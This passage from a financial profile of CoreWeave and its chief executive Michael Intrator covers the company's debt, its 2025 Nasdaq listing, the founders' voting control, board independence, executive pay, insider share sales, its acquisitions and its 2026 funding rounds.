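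Much of the description is accurate. Passages reproduced by Hedge Fund Alpha refer to a few large customers, long contracts and costly debt secured on assets, all of which appear in CoreWeave's own prospectus. The disagreement is over whether CoreWeave has anything its competitors lack. Kerrisdale thought it didn't, and attributed its success to timing and financial engineering. The shares still rose that day, helped by the Nvidia agreement, according to *CoreWeave shares rise despite Kerrisdale Capital short report* (2025).

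### The debt in 2026

CoreWeave's debt has grown nearly sixfold since the end of 2024. Fortune (2025) put it at $14 billion in November 2025. It was about $46.9 billion by the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

GPU-backed loans are still central. The law firm Kirkland (2026), which advised on the deals, describes an $8.5 billion loan with an investment-grade rating and a $3.1 billion loan that investors can trade among themselves. But CoreWeave has also borrowed heavily in its own name, without pledging chips or contracts. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) lists more than $10 billion of unsecured and convertible debt and a $1 billion investment from the trading firm Jane Street.

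In November 2026, early talks on a new loan backed by customer contracts suggested a yield of 7% to 7.5%, about half the yield on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds. Lenders seem to trust the customers much more than CoreWeave itself. Nitin Agrawal, CoreWeave's finance chief, told analysts that the parent company didn't intend to issue more unsecured debt at those yields through 2027.

CoreWeave lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026. Its interest expense was $846 million, four times its operating income of $207 million. Intrator called it a "breakout quarter", citing a revenue increase of more than $1 billion from the previous quarter. By then, customers had committed to $132.5 billion of future business, nearly three times CoreWeave's debt, although the company still has to build much of the capacity to deliver it. It expected to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on equipment and buildings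 in 2026, on revenue of about $13 billion.

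## How did Intrator take CoreWeave public, and what has he done since?

CoreWeave filed publicly for a stock-market listing on March 3, 2025, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq on March 28. The offering was worth $1.5 billion, a little over half of what the company had hoped for. Intrator held more than a third of the votes afterward, and he has remained chairman and chief executive. The share price rose above $180, then fell back to about $48 by December 2026.

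### The listing

The contract with OpenAI came a week after the filing. As part of the deal, CoreWeave agreed to issue OpenAI, one of its largest customers, $350 million of shares when it listed, separately from the public offering. That came to 8.75 million shares at the final price.

On March 20 CoreWeave proposed an offering of 49 million shares at $47 to $55 each, for up to $2.7 billion. Investors didn't want that many at that price, so a week later the company cut the offering to 37.5 million shares at $40. The cover of its prospectus shows who sold the shares and what the sellers received.

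| Seller | Shares | Value at $40 | After the banks' fee of $1.12 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 36,590,000 | $1,463.6 million | $1,422.6 million |
| Existing holders | 910,000 | $36.4 million | $35.4 million |
| Total | 37,500,000 | $1,500.0 million | $1,458.0 million |

The lower price and the smaller number of shares reduced the proceeds by about equal amounts. The original 49 million shares would have brought in $1.96 billion at $40, while the 37.5 million shares sold would have brought in $2.06 billion at $55.

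Even the reduced offering needed help from Nvidia, a CoreWeave supplier, which reportedly ordered $250 million of shares at $40 each, a sixth of the total. Later filings are consistent with that report, since they imply that Nvidia held about 6.4 million more shares at the start of 2026 than before the listing.

The shares opened at $39 on the first day and closed at $40. That morning, Intrator told CNBC that the wider economy was making the sale harder and that the company had sized it to match demand. In December 2025 he called the listing a success, noting that it came just before President Trump announced tariffs on April 2.

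| Date | Share price | Event | Multiple of listing price |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27, 2025 | $40.00 | Offering price | 1.0 |
| June 2025 | about $187 | Record high | 4.7 |
| December 31, 2025 | $71.61 | Year-end close | 1.8 |
| January 23, 2026 | $87.20 | Price Nvidia paid for new shares | 2.2 |
| April 15, 2026 | $109.00 | Price Jane Street paid for new shares | 2.7 |
| December 4, 2026 | about $48 | Friday's close | 1.2 |

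Investors who bought at $40 and held their shares were still ahead in December 2026, but those who bought near the peak had lost about three-quarters of their money. The listing was a poor way to raise cash, because CoreWeave sold shares for $1.5 billion that would have fetched $6.8 billion three months later. Its main benefit was probably access to further money. A listed company can sell new shares quickly at a known market price, and CoreWeave has done so repeatedly since. It has also joined the Nasdaq-100, an index of large non-financial companies, so funds that track the index have to own its shares.

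### Voting control

Public investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. The three founders hold all the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. On April 15, 2026, there were 443 million Class A shares and 100 million Class B shares, so the Class B shares carried about 1 billion of the 1.44 billion votes. The Class A shares made up 82% of the company's stock but carried 31% of the votes.

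| | Votes after the listing | Votes on April 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Intrator | 37.5% | 38.7% |
| Brian Venturo | 23.5% | 20.3% |
| Brannin McBee | 19.0% | 14.6% |
| All three | 79.9% | about 71% |

The individual 2026 figures come from the ownership table in CoreWeave's proxy statement. They add up to more than 71% because, for each founder, the table counts the shares he could soon obtain by exercising his options, but not the shares the other two could obtain. The 71% counts everyone's options at once.

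Excluding options, Intrator had 37.7% of the votes, almost the same as after the listing. Venturo and McBee lost voting power, probably because they converted more of their Class B shares into Class A shares to sell them. Intrator's voting power is far larger than his financial stake. In April 2026 he, his wife and related trusts and companies held about 11% of the shares, including those available through options.

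Intrator can't win a shareholder vote on his own, but in April the support of either co-founder would have given him a majority. He and McBee together had about 52% of the votes, excluding options. They could lose that majority if either sells more shares or if CoreWeave issues many new ones.

The founders can also slow their loss of control by swapping Class A shares from awards made before September 2024 for Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. That right ends about seven years after the listing at the latest, and would usually end sooner if Intrator no longer worked roughly full time for CoreWeave.

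### The board

Intrator chairs the board that supervises him as chief executive. The directors explain in the proxy statement that he knows the company and the industry well, having run CoreWeave since it began.

The main check on the founders' power is Glenn Hutchins, a co-founder of the technology investment firm Silver Lake, who has been lead independent director since March 2025. He helps set the agenda and can call meetings of the independent directors, which Intrator and Venturo don't attend. He also chairs the committee that sets Intrator's pay. But he and the other directors need shareholders' votes to keep their seats, and the founders have most of the votes.

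Jack Cogen's position was more awkward, because CoreWeave classed him as an independent director although he had been Intrator's boss at Natsource and a director of Hudson Ridge. Cogen and entities linked to him also held 15.3 million CoreWeave shares. Nasdaq's test is whether a relationship would interfere with a director's judgement, and the board decided that none of Cogen's would. He served on the board from September 2017 until June 2026 and sat on the audit committee, which reviews deals between the company and its insiders. He told the board on April 16, 2026, that he wouldn't stand again, and CoreWeave said that he had no disagreement with the company.

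His departure left five directors. Intrator and Venturo are executives. The other three, who all joined in the three months before the listing, are former Hewlett-Packard chief executive Meg Whitman, former Restoration Hardware finance chief Karen Boone and Hutchins.

Shareholders re-elected Intrator as a director on June 8, 2026, at CoreWeave's first annual meeting as a listed company, for a term that runs until 2029. He was the only candidate for the only seat up for election. Withheld votes had no effect under the election rules, so a single vote in favour would have been enough, and the result is weak evidence of what outside investors thought of him.

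### Pay

CoreWeave reported total pay for Intrator of $2.8 million in 2024 and $3.5 million in 2025. Those totals leave out his share awards, which were worth far more.

The awards are restricted stock units, promises of shares that he receives in instalments if he stays with the company. He received one on December 31, 2024, and another on March 12, 2025. Both also depended on an event such as a listing. Under accounting rules, such an award counts only if the company considers the event probable when it makes the award. CoreWeave did not consider it probable for either award, even though it made the second nine days after filing publicly to list. Both awards therefore appear as zero in the main pay table, and a footnote gives their values as $83.2 million and $20.0 million.

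Intrator received 530,432 shares from the two awards in 2025, worth $56.2 million when he got them. At the end of the year he was still due another 1.7 million shares, which were worth $122.8 million at the year-end price and would be worth about $82 million at $48 a share.

His cash pay was modest by comparison, with a salary of about $750,000 each year and a bonus that fell from $2 million to $750,000. The largest item in his reported pay for 2025 was $1.9 million related to an antitrust filing, which US law can require when someone acquires a large holding of a company's shares, including an executive who receives them as pay. CoreWeave paid the $850,000 filing fee and another $1.04 million to cover the tax on that benefit.

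CoreWeave says revenue and share price were the most important measures it used to link executives' pay to performance in 2025. Neither directly measures profit or debt, which is odd for a company that has borrowed so much to grow.

Another award that year went to Ernie Rogers of Magnetar, who left CoreWeave's board in March 2025 and joined its staff in June to work on financing. His package included 600,000 restricted stock units valued at $77.9 million. The company says it set his pay by looking at pay for similar jobs at CoreWeave or elsewhere.

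### Share sales

Intrator sold some of his shares before CoreWeave went public. The company arranged two tender offers, in which investors bought existing shares from its holders. Through them, he sold about $110 million of shares in December 2023 and about $50 million in October 2024.

By mid-October 2026, Intrator and entities linked to him had sold more than 10 million shares for nearly $1 billion, according to Dunya News' *CoreWeave CEO Intrator sells nearly $1 billion in shares since IPO* (2026), which retells a Reuters report based on regulatory filings. The sales began about two months after the June 2025 record. One explanation for the timing is that insiders had agreed not to sell for a period after the listing, and that restriction ended in August 2025.

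Most of the sales took place under pre-arranged trading plans. An executive often knows things about the company that other investors don't, and trading on such knowledge is illegal. To avoid this, the executive gives a broker written instructions at a time when he has no important inside information, for example to sell 50,000 shares a week if the price is above $80. Under US rules, a director or senior officer must then wait at least 90 days before the first trade, and he can't influence the sales once the plan is running.

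About $40 million of Intrator's sales fell outside the plans. He made them to pay tax on shares he had received as compensation, a common reason for executives to sell.

It is hard to infer much from the date of any one sale under a trading plan, but the total still matters because the executive decides to adopt the plan and chooses how much to sell. Intrator evidently wanted considerably less of his wealth in CoreWeave. That is common for a founder, though slightly at odds with his public confidence in the company's prospects.

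He has sold less than his co-founders relative to what he owns. The three have sold $3.3 billion of shares since the listing, including $2.4 billion in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Co-Founders Sell $2.4 Billion in Shares in 2026* (2026). Intrator accounts for about 30% of that total, but in April 2026 he held more than half of the founders' combined shares. The shares he held then would be worth nearly $3 billion at $48 each, though he may have sold some since. CoreWeave's rules require him to keep shares worth only five times his salary, or $3.75 million.

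### Two acquisitions, one of which failed

Intrator's first large purchase as head of a public company was Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers track and compare their attempts to train AI models. CoreWeave announced the deal the day after its public filing and completed it in May 2025. The acquisition gave CoreWeave software to sell in addition to time on its chips, and a link to developers who weren't yet renting from it.

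Intrator failed to complete a bigger acquisition. In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, a Bitcoin miner that had become one of CoreWeave's main data-centre landlords, for about $9 billion in shares. CoreWeave said the purchase would save it more than $10 billion in future rent.

A weakness of CoreWeave's offer was that its value depended on CoreWeave's share price. Core Scientific's shareholders were to receive 0.1235 of a CoreWeave share for each of their own, however much the price moved before the deal closed. The offer was worth $20.40 a share with CoreWeave at about $165, but would be worth only $17.29 at $140. CoreWeave's price fell, and some of Core Scientific's large shareholders objected. CoreWeave refused to raise its offer, and Core Scientific's shareholders voted the deal down on October 30.

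The refusal is defensible because CoreWeave avoided issuing many new shares and kept its leases. But it still depended on other companies to finish buildings on time, and the drawbacks of that dependence became clear within two weeks.

On November 10, Intrator told analysts that an outside data-centre developer was behind schedule. CoreWeave lowered its 2025 revenue forecast from $5.15–5.35 billion to $5.05–5.15 billion, Fortune reported. It also cut planned capital spending from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion. Intrator said the affected customer had agreed to a later schedule and that the contract had kept its full value. CoreWeave met the lower forecast, with revenue growing 168% to about $5.1 billion, and ended 2025 with 43 data centres.

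### Investors' money and the latest results

Nvidia bought another $2 billion of new shares in January 2026, at $87.20 each. In April, Jane Street, also a CoreWeave customer, paid $109 a share for its $1 billion stake. After the share price fell to $48, Nvidia's new shares were worth $1.1 billion and Jane Street's were worth $440 million.

CoreWeave lost more than 40% of its market value in October 2026 as investors worried about a possible AI bubble, according to trend.at's *CoreWeave übertrifft Umsatzprognosen deutlich* (2026). On November 10, Intrator presented third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, above analysts' average forecast of $3.55 billion. CoreWeave also raised its forecast for the year from $12.4–13.2 billion to $13.0–13.3 billion. The shares rose more than 7% in after-hours trading.

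EconoTimes' *CNBC Says Jim Cramer Is Less Skeptical of CoreWeave After Earnings* (2026) reports that revenue was 2.7 times that of the same quarter of 2025, but the net loss grew more than sixfold from $110 million. Intrator stressed that the adjusted operating margin had reached double digits a quarter ahead of plan. That margin leaves out interest, one of CoreWeave's biggest costs, and had already been in double digits a year earlier, so 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026) is too generous in saying that "profitability arrived a quarter early".

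On December 7, Intrator announced another round of funding. Jane Street agreed to invest $3 billion at $60 a share, 25% above the previous close, according to *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026). CoreWeave had also sold about $650 million of shares on the market that quarter and arranged a $4.3 billion loan, and it expected a new customer to pay more than $1.5 billion in advance. The company said it now had the money to deliver its existing contracts through 2027.

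Intrator presented the funding as a sign of investors' continued support, but that support has become more expensive. Jane Street will get 7 million shares at once and 43 million pre-funded warrants, which are rights to shares it has already largely paid for. It also gets the right to buy another 50 million shares at $95. Because that right is itself valuable, Jane Street is effectively paying less than $60 a share for the first 50 million. If it eventually takes all 100 million, the number of shares will be nearly a fifth higher than in April, and every other holder, including Intrator, will own a smaller part of the company.

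CoreWeave's shares fell 5.5% in response, to $45.31 in early trading that day, according to dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026). That left them 13% above their IPO price.
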